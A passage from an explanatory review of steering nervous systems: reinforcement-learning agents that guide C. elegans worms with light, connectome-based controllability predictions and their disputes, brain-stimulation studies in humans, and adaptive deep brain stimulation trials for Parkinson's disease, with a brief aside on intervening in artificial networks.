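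Training 20 agents separately on the same recordings and averaging their probabilities did help. If three agents give 0.56, 0.47 and 0.53, the average is 0.52 and the light goes on. The team used 30 agents for three of the genetic lines, where the agents disagreed more. Averaging 20 independent errors shrinks them by a factor of about 4.5, but agents that learn from the same 15 worms will also share some errors, which averaging doesn't remove. Li and colleagues report that training one agent takes about 40 minutes on a 2020 laptop.

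The method was not fully automatic. The team trained several ensembles for each line and chose one by looking at plots of their decisions. They rejected any ensemble that left the light always on or always off, and they wanted roughly symmetrical decisions, which training on randomly rotated data should produce. These checks required no knowledge of the worm's neurons.

### Six genetic lines

The team screened worms for a response to light, then picked and tested six lines, each with different light-sensitive neurons. In every condition they ran ten trials of ten minutes and measured how close the worm came to the target. In one control the light stayed off, and in the other it flashed at random for the same share of the time as under the agent. The random control was there to check whether worms reached the target by chance because light made them move more.

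| Line | Light-sensitive neurons | Effect of light | P value, agent vs no light | P value, agent vs random light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AIY | Excites | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |
| 2 | One AWC neuron (and weakly ASI) | Excites | 0.0005 | 0.003 |
| 3 | Eight types, including AIY | Silences | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| 4 | All neurons | Silences | 0.0008 | 0.010 |
| 5 | IL1 and PQR | Excites | 0.006 | 0.032 |
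| 6 | Motor neurons in the ventral cord | Excites | 0.92 | 0.48 |

A small P value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large an advantage for the agent. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the agents succeeded in lines 1 to 5 and failed in line 6. The result for line 5 against random light is weak because it comes from ten worms per condition, tested for a difference in one direction only.

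For Line 1, Li and colleagues also tested a rule that experts had worked out by hand in an earlier study for when to stimulate AIY to steer a worm. Both the rule and the agent beat the controls, and they did not differ significantly in the time they took to get a worm within half a centimetre of the target. With so few worms, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, after training on five hours of random flashes, the agent performed roughly as well as the rule the experts had derived from studying the neuron.

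Line 4 is the most surprising success, because light silences the worm's entire nervous system. The worm freezes, then moves more than usual when the light goes off, and the agent exploited that rebound. The five-second reward probably helped, since it covers both the freeze and the movement after it.

The failure in line 6 shows that it matters where the control signal enters, as it does in the linear model. The motor neurons in line 6 excite the muscles directly, but controlling them gave the agent no useful way to steer, so being close to the muscles evidently does not make a neuron a good place to intervene.

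Closest distance is a lenient measure because a worm that passes the target and crawls away scores as well as one that stays. These trials therefore show that an agent can bring a worm near a target, but not that the agent can keep it there.

### Reading behaviour instead of neurons

In control theory terms, the agent observes only a few visible effects of the state $x$. It never measures a neuron and has no equation for how the state changes. This is the method's main attraction for biology, because recording from every neuron in a moving animal is hard and, as Kim and Shlizerman objected, many circuits have no good model. With different training data, the same program worked whether the light excited one neuron or silenced all of them.

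The method needs some knowledge of the animal. Li and colleagues chose head and body angles as inputs because earlier research had found them relevant to how worms move. The agent might need other measurements for a different task.

A controller that measures only behaviour also cannot detect harm that doesn't show in that behaviour. The reward counts progress towards the target and, unlike a quadratic cost, does not penalise the use of light. Strong light can damage tissue, but nothing in the agent's 90 inputs or its reward registered damage, so for line 4 the team limited the agent to one-second pulses with four seconds of rest between them.

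### Guidance or remote control

Other researchers had used light to drive worms as passive soft robots. Li and colleagues argue that their system differs because the worm's nervous system and the agent both contribute to the result. They tested this by putting the trained agents in new situations without further training.

In the first test, the team placed a drop of edible bacteria on the far side of the dish and gave the agent a target slightly away from it. When the target was half a centimetre from the food, line 1 worms reached the food in eight of ten trials. Without an agent, none of ten did so within 20 minutes. Line 2 worms also did significantly better with an agent. When the target was a centimetre or more from the food, the advantage was no longer significant.

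In the second test, the team scattered 12 scraps of paper, with edges one to three millimetres long, between the worm and the food. The agent had no information about the scraps. With the agent's help, 11 of 20 line 1 worms reached the food, compared with none of 20 without it. For line 2 the figures were 13 and 2. For line 3 they were 2 and 0, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The claim of cooperation is clearly right in one sense, because the agent sends only a single on-or-off signal and the worm's own nervous system has to produce the crawling and turning. This is also why such a simple controller can be enough. As Li, Kreiman and Ramanathan put it in Harvard MCB's *AI Agents Help Worms Find Food by Integrating with Their Nervous Systems*, "animals are already very good at what they do".

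It is harder to show that the worms weighed their own senses against the light. A worm that wanders around a wrong target might run into food half a centimetre away by accident. Counting how often worms stray that far in other directions, or repeating the test with worms that cannot smell, would help check this. Similarly, a controller that keeps correcting the worm's course might get even a machine that cannot sense obstacles past scraps of paper this small. Better evidence is that only one worm left the food after reaching it in 270 trials with food, although the agent stayed on.

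Li told Harvard Magazine in *Computational Control of a Living Brain?* (2024) that the agent's role was "more like GPS" than mind control. The agent could guide the worm until the worm found something it wanted more. This is good when the aim is to help an animal find food, because the worm can correct the agent's mistakes. It would be a failure in many safety uses, where the aim is to keep a system away from something it is drawn to.

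### What the agents reveal about the circuit

Li and colleagues tested the trained agents on an imaginary worm fixed about a centimetre to the left of the target, and mapped their decisions for all 1,296 combinations of 36 body angles and 36 head angles. In line 1, the agents tend to turn the light on when the head points at the target, which makes sense because exciting AIY mostly sends the worm forward. In line 2, the light mostly makes the worm reverse, and the agents learned to use it at particular combinations of head and body angle.

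The maps for lines 2 and 3 looked very similar, although the light excites one neuron in line 2 and silences many in line 3. The team then tested each of the three best agents on all three lines. The line 1 agent brought line 1 worms to within 0.28 centimetres of the target on average, but it tended to drive line 2 worms away and brought them only to within 1.48 centimetres on average. Line 3 worms did better with the line 2 agent than with the line 3 agent, possibly because line 2's stronger response to light gave its agent clearer data to learn from.

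The difference between two maps predicted how well an agent would do on another line, with an $r^2$ of 0.86. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because three of the nine pairings matched an agent with its own line, where the difference is zero by definition, and the other six have only three distinct differences among them.

A map does give causal information, because it shows that stimulating these neurons in these postures is enough to bring a worm to a target. It doesn't show how the worm uses the neurons without light stimulation, or which of the eight types in line 3 matter. Very different interventions also produced similar maps, so a similar policy is poor evidence of a similar circuit.

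Li (2024) came to much the same view in a doctoral thesis, *Adding to and building up very small nervous systems*. Li started the project hoping that adding artificial neurons to a living brain would show how a nervous system is built up. After three years the system worked, but Li concluded that it "really didn't tell me much" about that question and moved on to other models.

*State-switching navigation strategies in C. elegans are beneficial for chemotaxis* stimulated the same AWC neuron as line 2, with over 3,000 light pulses, but fitted the results to a model in which the worm switches between behavioural states. The light changed the probability of switching. Disrupting interneurons such as AIB changed how the worms moved, but not how their switching depended on what they sensed. A map of when to turn on a light can't separate how the worm moves from how its switching depends on what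 it senses.

Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) give a sharper warning about learned controllers in *The digital sphinx*. They used deep reinforcement learning to connect a simulated network based on the worm's connectome to a simulated fruit fly, and the fly walked. Worm brains did not evolve to move six legs, so successful behaviour is not evidence that the model captures the biology. The trained part connecting the two can produce much of the behaviour itself. Li's agent can do this less because it can only switch a light, but in both cases the training rewards achieving a result rather than explaining it.

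### Learned stimulation in other animals

*Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement* (Dastin-van Rijn, Sachse and colleagues, 2025) also used behaviour alone to tune stimulation, in this case in rats. The rats had to switch between following a light and choosing a fixed side while an electrode stimulated the striatum, a region deep in the brain. After each trial, an algorithm fitted a curve of reaction time against current strength, with a margin of uncertainty. It chose the next current by balancing strengths that looked promising against strengths whose effects were still uncertain. Over 775 trials per rat, it found a setting that shortened reaction times in every animal, by about as much as the best setting from earlier work.

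This is a simpler problem than steering a worm because the algorithm looks for one good number for each rat and does not respond to what the rat is doing at that moment. Reaction time is also an incomplete measure, since a careless rat can be fast, but in an earlier group of rats the team found that stimulation cut reaction times by about 59 milliseconds without lowering accuracy.

A system can also use learning to measure behaviour rather than to decide how to respond to it. Naidoo's *AI “Mind Control” Can Stop Animal Behaviors in a Split Second* describes YORU, a system in which a deep network learns to recognise a behaviour on video and triggers feedback in real time. The researchers decide what that feedback should be.

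Researchers who steer cockroaches with small electronic stimulators have explicitly designed their systems to use the animal's own skill. In University of Osaka's *AI-powered terrain recognition helps cyborg cockroaches navigate faster* (2026), a classifier identifies the terrain with 92% accuracy on recorded data, and the controller adjusts the stimulation to suit it. This reduced unnecessary steering, and the stated challenge was to avoid compromising the insect's natural ability to move. University of Osaka's *AI listens to insect body signals to guide cyborg cockroaches* (2026) describes a system that uses internal physiological signals to guide the insect more gently.

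Model-guided stimulation takes the opposite approach to Li's by comparing stimulation sites in a model before stimulating any of them. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025), two macaques chose between two answers in a visual recognition task, and the researchers tried to push their choices towards one of them. They fitted a model of the visual cortex to recordings from each monkey, tried combinations of images and stimulation sites in the model, and then tested the most promising ones in the monkey. Li's agents could stimulate only the neurons the team had made light-sensitive, and could not have predicted that line 6 would fail.

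## What a wiring diagram says about where to intervene

Li and colleagues found by trial and error that the motor neurons in line 6 were a poor place to apply light. Surgeons who implant electrodes in people get far fewer attempts, so it would help to know in advance where stimulation will have the desired effect. The obvious guide is the wiring diagram, which is nearly complete for the worm and much coarser for the human brain. Researchers have tested predictions from both.

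### Neurons the worm needs to control its muscles

In *Network control principles predict neuron function in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome*, Yan, Vértes and colleagues (2017) set out to predict from wiring alone which neurons matter for movement. They began with the worm's response to gentle touch. The worm moves backward when touched near the head and forward when touched near the tail. A few touch-sensing neurons detect the contact, and the signal travels through a network of 279 neurons to 95 muscles.

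The simplest method is to trace paths and look for neurons whose removal cuts some muscles off from the touch neurons. In the worm, this method finds none, because the wiring is so dense that removing any one class of neurons (a group of similar cells, such as the left and right AVA) still leaves a path to every muscle.

Yan and colleagues therefore asked how many muscles the touch neurons can control *independently*. Suppose unit 1 acts on unit 2 with strength 0.4 and on unit 3 with strength 0.8, and the input enters at unit 1. If units 2 and 3 start at zero and decay at the same rate, unit 3 is always twice as active as unit 2, so the input reaches both units but cannot set them separately. More generally, a layer of $m$ neurons can control at most $m$ muscles independently.

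To apply this to the worm, the team linearised its dynamics around a resting state, with the touch neurons as inputs and the muscles as outputs. They then treated the count as a maximum-flow problem in which each neuron and each connection can carry only one signal. The result depends only on which connections exist, so the team didn't need to know the connections' strengths, most of which nobody has measured.

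In the intact worm, the touch neurons can control 89 of the 95 muscles independently. The team deleted each of 103 neuron classes in turn and recounted the controllable muscles. Only nine classes lowered the count when deleted: the seven major classes of motor neuron (DA, DB, DD, VA, VB, VD and AS), the interneuron AVA, and another motor neuron, PDB. A second analysis, with the motor neurons as targets instead of the muscles, added AVB, AVD and PVC, for a total of twelve.

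Earlier experiments had already linked eleven of the twelve to movement. This agreement is encouraging, but it was a fairly easy test, since motor neurons connect directly to muscles and a cruder method might have picked them too. The new prediction was PDB, one of five motor neurons that carry independent signals to seven muscles, which lets the touch neurons control five of the seven independently. Without PDB, signals still reach all seven muscles, but they pass through only four neurons, so the touch neurons can control only four muscles independently.

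The team also made predictions about single neurons in the DD class, whose six members appear to have similar wiring. DD04, DD05 and DD06 belong to a group of 13 motor neurons that serve 15 muscles, so losing any one of them reduces the number of muscles the worm can control by one. Signals to another 16 muscles pass through 27 neurons, including DD01, DD02 and DD03. If one of these three dies, the remaining 26 are still more than enough to control those 16 muscles.

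### The predictions tested with a laser

To test this, the researchers killed individual neurons with a laser and filmed the worms crawling on food. Software described each worm's posture with four numbers, each measuring how much of one basic body shape was present. Control worms had a mock operation.

| Neuron killed | Predicted to reduce muscle control? | Worms (killed / control) | Change in movement |
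|---|---|---|---|
| PDB | Yes | 43 / 35 | Deep turns less biased toward the belly side |
| DD02 | No | 52 / 58 | None significant |
| DD03 | No | 21 / 23 | None significant |
| DD04 | Yes | 18 / 23 | Less tail movement |
| DD05 | Yes | 48 / 58 | Less tail movement |

Worms normally make most of their deepest turns toward the belly. The share was 81.9% in control worms and 63.8% in worms without PDB (P < 0.0005). The P values for reduced tail movement ranged from 0.0008 to 0.03 for DD04 and DD05.

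All five predictions held. The contrast within the DD class is the best evidence for the method, because biologists had no obvious reason to expect these neurons to differ. The DD03 result comes from only 21 worms, but the same experiment detected the effect of losing DD04 with 18 worms, so it would probably have detected a similar-sized effect from losing DD03.

The test matches the prediction only loosely, though. The calculation predicted that movement would change but not how, and nobody foresaw the lost bias toward the belly. The calculation also concerned control from the touch neurons, while the films showed worms crawling spontaneously.

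Errors in the wiring diagram don't seem to affect the predictions much. The diagram came from only two animals, so the team deleted weak links, added new ones and rewired others at random, changing up to 100 links. The predictions for PDB and the seven major motor neuron classes remained stable. The prediction for AVA was the least robust.

A more serious limitation for someone choosing where to intervene is that the calculation identifies neurons the worm needs, which may be poor places to steer it from. Eight of the twelve classes are motor neurons, yet Li's agent could not steer worms by exciting motor neurons in the ventral cord. Yan and colleagues also point out that their method can't distinguish two behaviours that use the same input and output neurons. To tell them apart, researchers would need the strengths of the connections or recordings of activity.

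### Average and modal controllability

No map of the human brain shows every neuron, but diffusion imaging can be used to estimate how strongly each pair of brain regions is connected. This type of MRI follows the movement of water along the bundles of nerve fibres that make up white matter, and software estimates the connections from that movement. In *Controllability of structural brain networks*, Gu, Pasqualetti and colleagues (2015) mapped the brains of eight adults this way, dividing each into 234 regions. They scaled each map so that activity would die away, and used it as the matrix $A$ in the linear equation. Then they asked how well a controller could steer the whole network from each region alone.

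The smallest eigenvalue of the Gramian averaged $2.5 \times 10^{-23}$. Moving the system in the hardest direction would therefore take an energy of about $4 \times 10^{22}$, compared with about 7.8 to reach the target in the two-unit example. Gu and colleagues concluded that a single region can control the brain in theory but that this is extremely hard in practice. They then turned to less demanding measures of a region's control.

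*Average controllability* was meant to reflect the average energy needed to reach all targets. Calculating that energy requires inverting the Gramian, which is unreliable when an eigenvalue is so close to zero. Gu and colleagues instead added up the Gramian's diagonal entries. This sum measures how much activity a single pulse in the region produces across the network over time. They interpret a high value to mean that the region can move the brain into many easily reached states.

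*Modal controllability* is based on the network's modes, which are patterns of activity that keep their shape from one step to the next, apart from a change in size or sign. For region $i$ it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_j (1 - \lambda_j^2)\, v_{ij}^2,$$

where $v_{ij}$ is how strongly the region takes part in mode $j$, and $\lambda_j$ is the factor by which that mode is multiplied at each step. A region scores highly if it mostly takes part in modes that fade quickly. Gu and colleagues interpret this as the ability to push the brain into states that are hard to reach.

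Suppose a central region is joined to two outer regions by connections of strength 0.5. The central region has an average controllability of 2 and a modal controllability of 0.5, while each outer region has values of 1.5 and 0.75. Although the central region has the highest average controllability, it is the only region where a controller cannot fully control the network, because both outer regions always receive the same signal from it.

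In the brain maps, average controllability was highest in strongly connected regions (the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91), and modal controllability was highest in weakly connected ones (−0.99). Gu and colleagues found similar correlations in scans of 85 other people and in data from macaques. They also looked at the 30 highest-scoring regions on each measure, correcting for the size of each brain system. For average controllability, 30% of the top regions were in the default mode system, which is active at rest. For modal controllability, 32% were in two systems involved in demanding tasks.

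From this, Gu and colleagues suggested that the default mode system helps the brain move between functions that take little effort, while the other two systems help it switch to more effortful ones. They treat the energy in the equation as similar to mental effort, but acknowledge that the exact relationship between mathematical controllability and what psychologists call cognitive control "remains elusive".

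### The dispute over random networks

In *Warnings and caveats in brain controllability* (2018), Tu, Rocha and colleagues repeated the analysis on four public datasets of human brain scans and a fifth dataset from worms. In all four human datasets, the smallest eigenvalue for control from one region averaged between about $-8 \times 10^{-17}$ and $-2 \times 10^{-14}$. A Gramian can't have negative eigenvalues, so these numbers must be rounding errors. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, which is too few to tell $10^{-23}$ from zero when the largest eigenvalue is 1 or more. So neither team's figures could establish whether one region is enough.

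Tu and colleagues then capped the energy at $10^{10}$, still a very generous limit, and counted how many regions a controller would need. In a dataset with 110 regions, it needed 46 to 52 of them. It needed 49 when starting with the most connected regions, 51 when starting with the least connected, and 46 and 47 in two random orders. In this test, knowing which regions were hubs did not help choose where to intervene. In a smaller dataset with 66 regions, the controller needed about 30% of them.

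For the worm, whose map includes the direction of each connection, the team used a method that doesn't account for energy. It required 18 control points in one animal and 21 in another.

They also randomly rewired the human networks and measured both kinds of controllability again. The scores tracked connection strength just as before. A little algebra explains why. When connections have the same strength in both directions, as they do in these brain maps, the formula for modal controllability simplifies to

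$$\phi_i = 1 - \sum_k a_{ik}^2,$$

where $a_{ik}$ is the strength of the connection between regions $i$ and $k$. For weak connections, average controllability is approximately

$$1 + \sum_k a_{ik}^2.$$

Tu and colleagues note that this approximation already appeared in the supplement to Gu's paper. Both measures depend mostly on the squared strengths of a region's own connections and hardly at all on the rest of the network. The correlations with connection strength would therefore appear in almost any network of this kind, biological or not.

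Pasqualetti, Gu and Bassett defended the original conclusions in a published reply, *RE: Warnings and Caveats in Brain Controllability*. They cited a proof that the brain networks they studied are controllable from any single region for almost every choice of connection strengths. Since the proof uses only the pattern of connections, it avoids the rounding problem. They called the limit of $10^{10}$ arbitrary and agreed that single-region control takes an extremely large amount of energy, a point already made in Gu's paper. They also compared the average, modal and boundary controllability of brain networks with that of eight types of random network. Boundary controllability measures how well a region can link or separate groups of regions. The brain networks formed a distinct cluster on these measures.

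In *Brain Controllability*, Suweis, Tu and colleagues (2019) answered that the cluster depended on how the other side had assigned connection strengths to the random networks. Different types of network separated clearly under some settings of the strength distribution but overlapped under others. Suweis and colleagues also questioned how many regions and datasets the proof had covered. More practically, they objected that the linear approximation is least trustworthy for the enormous inputs that single-region control would need.

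The proof gives good reason to think the linear model is controllable from one region in the strict sense, but both sides agree that this has no practical use in choosing where to stimulate. The claims about the roles of different brain systems are weaker, because the two measures capture little beyond the strength of a region's connections. Pasqualetti, Gu and Bassett point to studies in which controllability varied with age, cognitive ability and brain injury. Those findings could be real and still reflect differences in connection strength. Suweis and colleagues reasonably ask researchers to include simpler measures in the same analysis and check whether controllability adds anything.

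In a set of slides titled *Brain controllability*, Allegra (2021) proposed keeping the control theory but replacing the scan-based matrix with one fitted to recorded brain activity.

### Predictions compared with real stimulation

Doctors sometimes implant electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy to find the source of their seizures, which lets researchers test these models. In *White Matter Network Architecture Guides Direct Electrical Stimulation Through Optimal State Transitions*, Stiso, Khambhati and colleagues (2018) recorded such patients' brain activity before and after pulses of current. They used a linear model built from each patient's scan to predict the later activity from the starting activity and the pulse, then compared the prediction with the recording.

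The mean correlation was 0.036, which accounts for about 0.1% of the variation, even though the team used the best-matching moment of each simulated run. The real wiring still did significantly better than randomly rewired networks, including ones that preserved the relationship between distance and connection strength. White matter evidently affects where a pulse goes, but the model explains far too little to be used for choosing a patient's stimulation site. Stiso and colleagues note that the model leaves out everything else the brain is doing at the time.

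They also calculated the energy needed to move the brain into a state associated with good memory, and found that more distant starting states required more energy. Those energies came from the model, so the result doesn't show that the calculated input would have worked in a patient.

In *Functional control of electrophysiological network architecture using direct neurostimulation in humans*, Khambhati, Kahn and colleagues (2019) studied a much larger sample of 94 patients and 248 stimulation sites. A program trained to recognise activity linked to successful memory formation scored each patient's brain state before and after stimulation. The score improved more when the stimulated site had higher modal controllability (P < 0.05). Given the algebra above, this may simply mean that weakly connected sites worked better.

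Before stimulation, the team also recorded activity to measure *coherence*, the degree to which the rhythms of two regions vary together. In three of the four frequency bands tested, regions more coherent with the stimulated site changed more after stimulation. Within each hemisphere, pairs of regions with stronger white-matter connections had lower coherence in the two highest bands, the opposite of what the team had expected.

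*Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation's mnemonic effects* (2023) links stimulation's effects on memory to both functional and anatomical maps of the brain. The electrode's position also matters. In *Medial temporal lobe functional connectivity predicts stimulation-induced theta power* (2018), stimulation in or near white matter changed theta, a slow brain rhythm, in distant regions, while stimulation in grey matter had no significant effect on average.

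Current also doesn't simply spread along the wiring. *Awakening* (2019) describes experiments that stimulated a relay station for vision deep in the brain. Activity rose in the first visual area of the cortex but fell in the areas beyond it, because a brief burst of excitation gave way to longer inhibition. A linear model in which every connection is positive predicts a rise in all these areas. Scan-based maps have this flaw because they show that two regions are connected but not whether one excites or inhibits the other.

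*Temporal sequences of brain activity at rest* (2020) used a white-matter model to explain which states the brain tends to move between on its own. The model let input enter at every region, which avoids the huge energies needed to control the brain from a single region. The result therefore offers little guidance on where to put one electrode.

### An atlas of signals in the worm

The worm allows a much more direct comparison of wiring with activity. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used light to activate neurons in the head one at a time while recording the responses of the others. Across 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of those in the head. By a strict statistical test, 1,310 pairs, or 6%, showed a reliable response.

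The team also simulated the experiment using the connectome. They estimated the strength of each connection from the number of synapses, and its sign from the genes the neurons express. Pairs with a larger predicted response tended to have a larger measured one. Across all pairs, however, the predictions had an $R^2$ below zero, which means they fit the measurements worse than predicting the average response for every pair.

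The estimated connection strengths and signs may have been wrong, so the researchers fitted both to their measurements, allowing only the connections in the wiring diagram. The agreement improved but was still poor, which suggests that signals also travel by routes missing from the diagram.

One such route is the release of neuropeptides, which diffuse between neurons without crossing a synapse. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the simulation predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it, but all three responded strongly. These responses were weaker or absent in mutant worms with a defect in peptide release. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only this way, and consider that an underestimate. The wiring predicted signals somewhat better in the mutants, though still poorly.

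The atlas was also better than the wiring at predicting which neurons are active together when nobody stimulates the worm. This comparison is limited because the worms were immobilised and their genetic modifications made them sluggish. The simulation also depends on assumptions about how neurons respond, and mistakes in those assumptions would make the connectome look worse than it is. But many pairs of neurons with a direct synapse showed no response, and that discrepancy doesn't depend on the simulation.

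These results do not contradict Yan and colleagues. Their method counts independent routes to the muscles, which requires only a list of connections. Predicting the size of a response also requires the strengths and signs of those connections and the properties of every neuron. In addition, the atlas covers only the head, while the ablation tests concerned motor neurons. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) describes the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved, but wiring as a relatively good predictor in circuits for locomotion. Yan's method may therefore have been tested on a circuit where wiring predicts relatively well.

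### Why the same wiring can produce different activity

Even a perfect map of the synapses would omit how much of its activity each unit retains from one step to the next, which can determine whether activity fades or grows. Suppose two units excite each other with strength 0.4 and each retains a fraction $r$ of its activity. If both start at the same level, each step multiplies their activity by $r + 0.4$. When $r$ is 0.5, the factor is 0.9 and the activity fades. If $r$ is 0.7 and the wiring is unchanged, the factor is 1.1 and the activity grows until something outside the linear equation stops it.

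A recording can reveal $r$, because a unit given a pulse of size 1 has activity $r$ one step later. Real neurons differ from one another and respond nonlinearly, so one recording would not be enough, but activity data can settle questions that a more detailed map of the synapses would leave open. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) takes a similar approach, using data as well as wiring to model part of the worm's movement circuit. It stimulates the simulated neurons one at a time and compares the responses with Randi's atlas.

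### When every weight is known

Most of these uncertainties disappear in an artificial network. Developers know every weight, and no chemical carries signals outside the wiring. Running the network gives its exact activity for any input, so the calculation that failed for the worm is routine. Developers can also build something like Randi's atlas by changing one activation, running the model again and recording what else changes. They couldn't test every combination of units and prompts in a large model, but each trial takes little compute and does the model no lasting damage.

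Knowing a model's exact weights still isn't enough to decide where to intervene. A good place to intervene for one prompt may be a poor one for another, and the weights aren't labeled by function. In the worm, the muscles are an obvious set of outputs to control. To make a language model more honest, though, researchers first have to define honesty and find a way to measure it. Otherwise, they can use the weights to work out how to change any activation, but not which one to change.

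The dispute over brain controllability is a warning for anyone who ranks a model's parts as control points, because a ranking can look meaningful and still mostly reflect the sizes of the weights. Researchers can check for this by comparing the ranking with the weights' sizes and by repeating the analysis on a network with shuffled weights. They should test units by adjusting their activations as well as deleting them, because a behaviour may depend on a unit that is a poor place to steer it from, as with the worm's motor neurons.

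## Adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease

Stiso's white-matter model was too inaccurate to guide treatment, but some people with Parkinson's disease already have implants that record their brain activity and adjust stimulation in response. The controller in these implants compares one number from these recordings with one or two thresholds and raises or lowers the current accordingly, without using a model of the brain.

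In Parkinson's disease, the brain cells that produce dopamine slowly die, causing tremor, stiffness and slow movement. The main drug, levodopa, helps most patients, but its effect can start to wear off between doses. After four to six years, about 40% of patients also develop *dyskinesia*, involuntary movements caused by the treatment. Patients then alternate between "on" time, when their symptoms are under control, and "off" time, when the symptoms return.

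In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon places electrodes in one of two small regions that help control movement, the subthalamic nucleus or the internal globus pallidus. Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* that surgeons have implanted at least 300,000 deep brain stimulation devices for all conditions. Conventional stimulation is open loop, meaning the current stays the same all day. The current can therefore be too weak when the patient's medication wears off and too strong when the medication is at its peak.

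### The signal and the two rules

The electrode that delivers the current can also record the combined electrical activity of nearby neurons. In Parkinson's disease, this activity often has a strong rhythm in the *beta band*, about 13 to 30 cycles per second. Beta activity tends to be high when a patient is slow and stiff, and both levodopa and stimulation lower it. *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) describes how a commercial implant uses this signal. The device measures the rhythm's strength in a narrow band around the patient's own peak frequency, which can be as low as 8 cycles per second, and compares it with thresholds that act as the setpoint. Medication and movement are disturbances because they change the signal from outside the loop.

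In *single-threshold* mode, the current rises to an upper limit when beta is above the threshold and falls to a lower limit when beta is below it. Each change takes about a quarter of a second by default. The aim is to shorten beta bursts that last more than half a second, which researchers have linked to symptoms. *Controlling Parkinson's Disease With Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation* (Little, Pogosyan and colleagues, 2014) used an early version of this rule on patients who had recently had surgery.

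*Dual-threshold* mode works over minutes and is meant to follow the rise and fall of medication. If $b$ is beta strength and $u$ is the current, the rule is

$$\frac{du}{dt} = \begin{cases} +r_{\text{up}} & \text{if } b > b_{\text{high}} \\ 0 & \text{if } b_{\text{low}} \le b \le b_{\text{high}} \\ -r_{\text{down}} & \text{if } b < b_{\text{low}} \end{cases}$$

with $u$ always between its two limits. By default, the current takes 2.5 minutes to climb and 5 minutes to come down.

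Suppose the limits are 2.0 and 3.0 milliamperes, the thresholds are 100 and 200 in arbitrary units, and every extra 0.1 milliamperes lowers beta by 10. If the climb and descent times are for the whole range, the current rises by 0.4 milliamperes a minute and falls by 0.2. While the patient's medication is working, beta is at 150 and the current is at 2.0. As the medication wears off, beta climbs to 240, and the device starts to raise the current. After a minute, the current is 2.4 and beta is back to 200, so the device holds the current steady. The patient then takes another dose, which brings beta down to 80. The device lowers the current to 2.2 over the next minute, which brings beta back up to 100.

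With the same patient and a single threshold of 150, the device would raise the current straight to 3.0 milliamperes when beta reached 240. Beta would drop to 140, the current would return to 2.0, and beta would rise again. This cycle would repeat for as long as the medication was wearing off. The gap between two thresholds prevents this. It also means the same beta reading can occur with different currents, depending on what happened earlier.

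### Tuning without a model

Clinicians find all these values by testing them on the patient. Stanslaski and colleagues describe the steps for dual-threshold mode. With the patient off medication, the clinician sets the upper current limit to the highest safe current that controls symptoms with few side effects. With the patient on medication, the clinician sets the lower limit to the lowest current that still controls symptoms. The clinician then takes the patient off medication again and records beta for 30 seconds at each limit. Beta at the lower current limit becomes the upper threshold, and beta at the upper current limit becomes the lower threshold.

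This rule doesn't require knowing the matrix $A$ or minimising an objective function. It also doesn't use the size of the error, so the current rises at the same rate whether beta is 201 or 400. Researchers have tried similar threshold rules on the activations of chat models.

The method still depends on a good deal of earlier knowledge. Surgeons already knew where to put the electrode, and researchers had shown that more current usually lowers beta and that lower beta usually goes with easier movement. If either relationship were reversed, the same rule would make the patient worse. Feedback can compensate for not knowing an effect's strength, but the designer has to get its direction right.

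The limits also keep errors small. In some earlier studies the current could fall to zero, and in at least one of them symptoms sometimes returned. With the newer devices, the clinician sets a minimum current, and the maximum is usually less than one milliampere above it. Patients can also return to a fixed current by pausing the adaptive mode.

### ADAPT-PD

The largest test so far is the ADAPT-PD trial, which Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues (2025) report in *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease*. They enrolled 68 people who were already stable on continuous stimulation. Patients spent about a month being measured on their usual settings, up to two months having the adaptive modes adjusted, and then 30 days in each mode they could tolerate. Forty used dual-threshold mode and 35 used single-threshold mode, including 30 who tried both in random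 order without knowing which was which.

The main measure was "on" time without troublesome dyskinesia, which patients recorded in a diary every half hour. Adaptive stimulation counted as successful for a patient if their daily total was at most two hours lower than with continuous stimulation. The goal was success in at least half the patients.

| | Single threshold | Dual threshold |
|---|---|---|
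| Patients | 35 | 40 |
| Successes | 79% | 91% |
| Successes, counting patients who found the mode unacceptable | 64% | 79% |
| Change in good "on" time per day | +0.6 hours | +1.3 hours |
| Change in "off" time per day | −0.7 hours | −1.6 hours |
| Stimulation energy | −15% | −13% |

Both modes met the goal, but the goal was lenient. A patient who lost an hour and a half of good time every day would have counted as a success, though even a one-hour change matters clinically.

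The two-hour limit replaced an earlier one that allowed patients to lose up to one standard deviation of good time. Bronte-Stewart reports in *Chronic Adaptive DBS Provides Similar "On" Time with Trend of Improvement* that 92% of patients met the earlier limit in single-threshold mode and 95% in dual-threshold mode. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that basing the limit on the spread of the patients' own results made a false positive more likely. The new limit is stricter, but the researchers adopted it after the fact, so the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) treats the results as only descriptive.

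The table's third row comes from the same document. Some patients disliked a mode during the adjustment period and were not included in the main analysis of that mode. Counting them as failures lowers both success rates, and the lower confidence limit for single-threshold mode falls to 46%, below the goal of 50%.

The biggest weakness is the comparison with continuous stimulation. Everyone had continuous stimulation first and knew when they had switched, because randomisation decided only the order of the two adaptive modes. Expectation and two months of extra attention from specialists could each explain some of the extra good time in the diaries. Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, point out that reprogramming a continuous device typically brings gains of about the same size. Starting a device-based treatment such as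 deep brain stimulation often adds three to five hours of good time a day.

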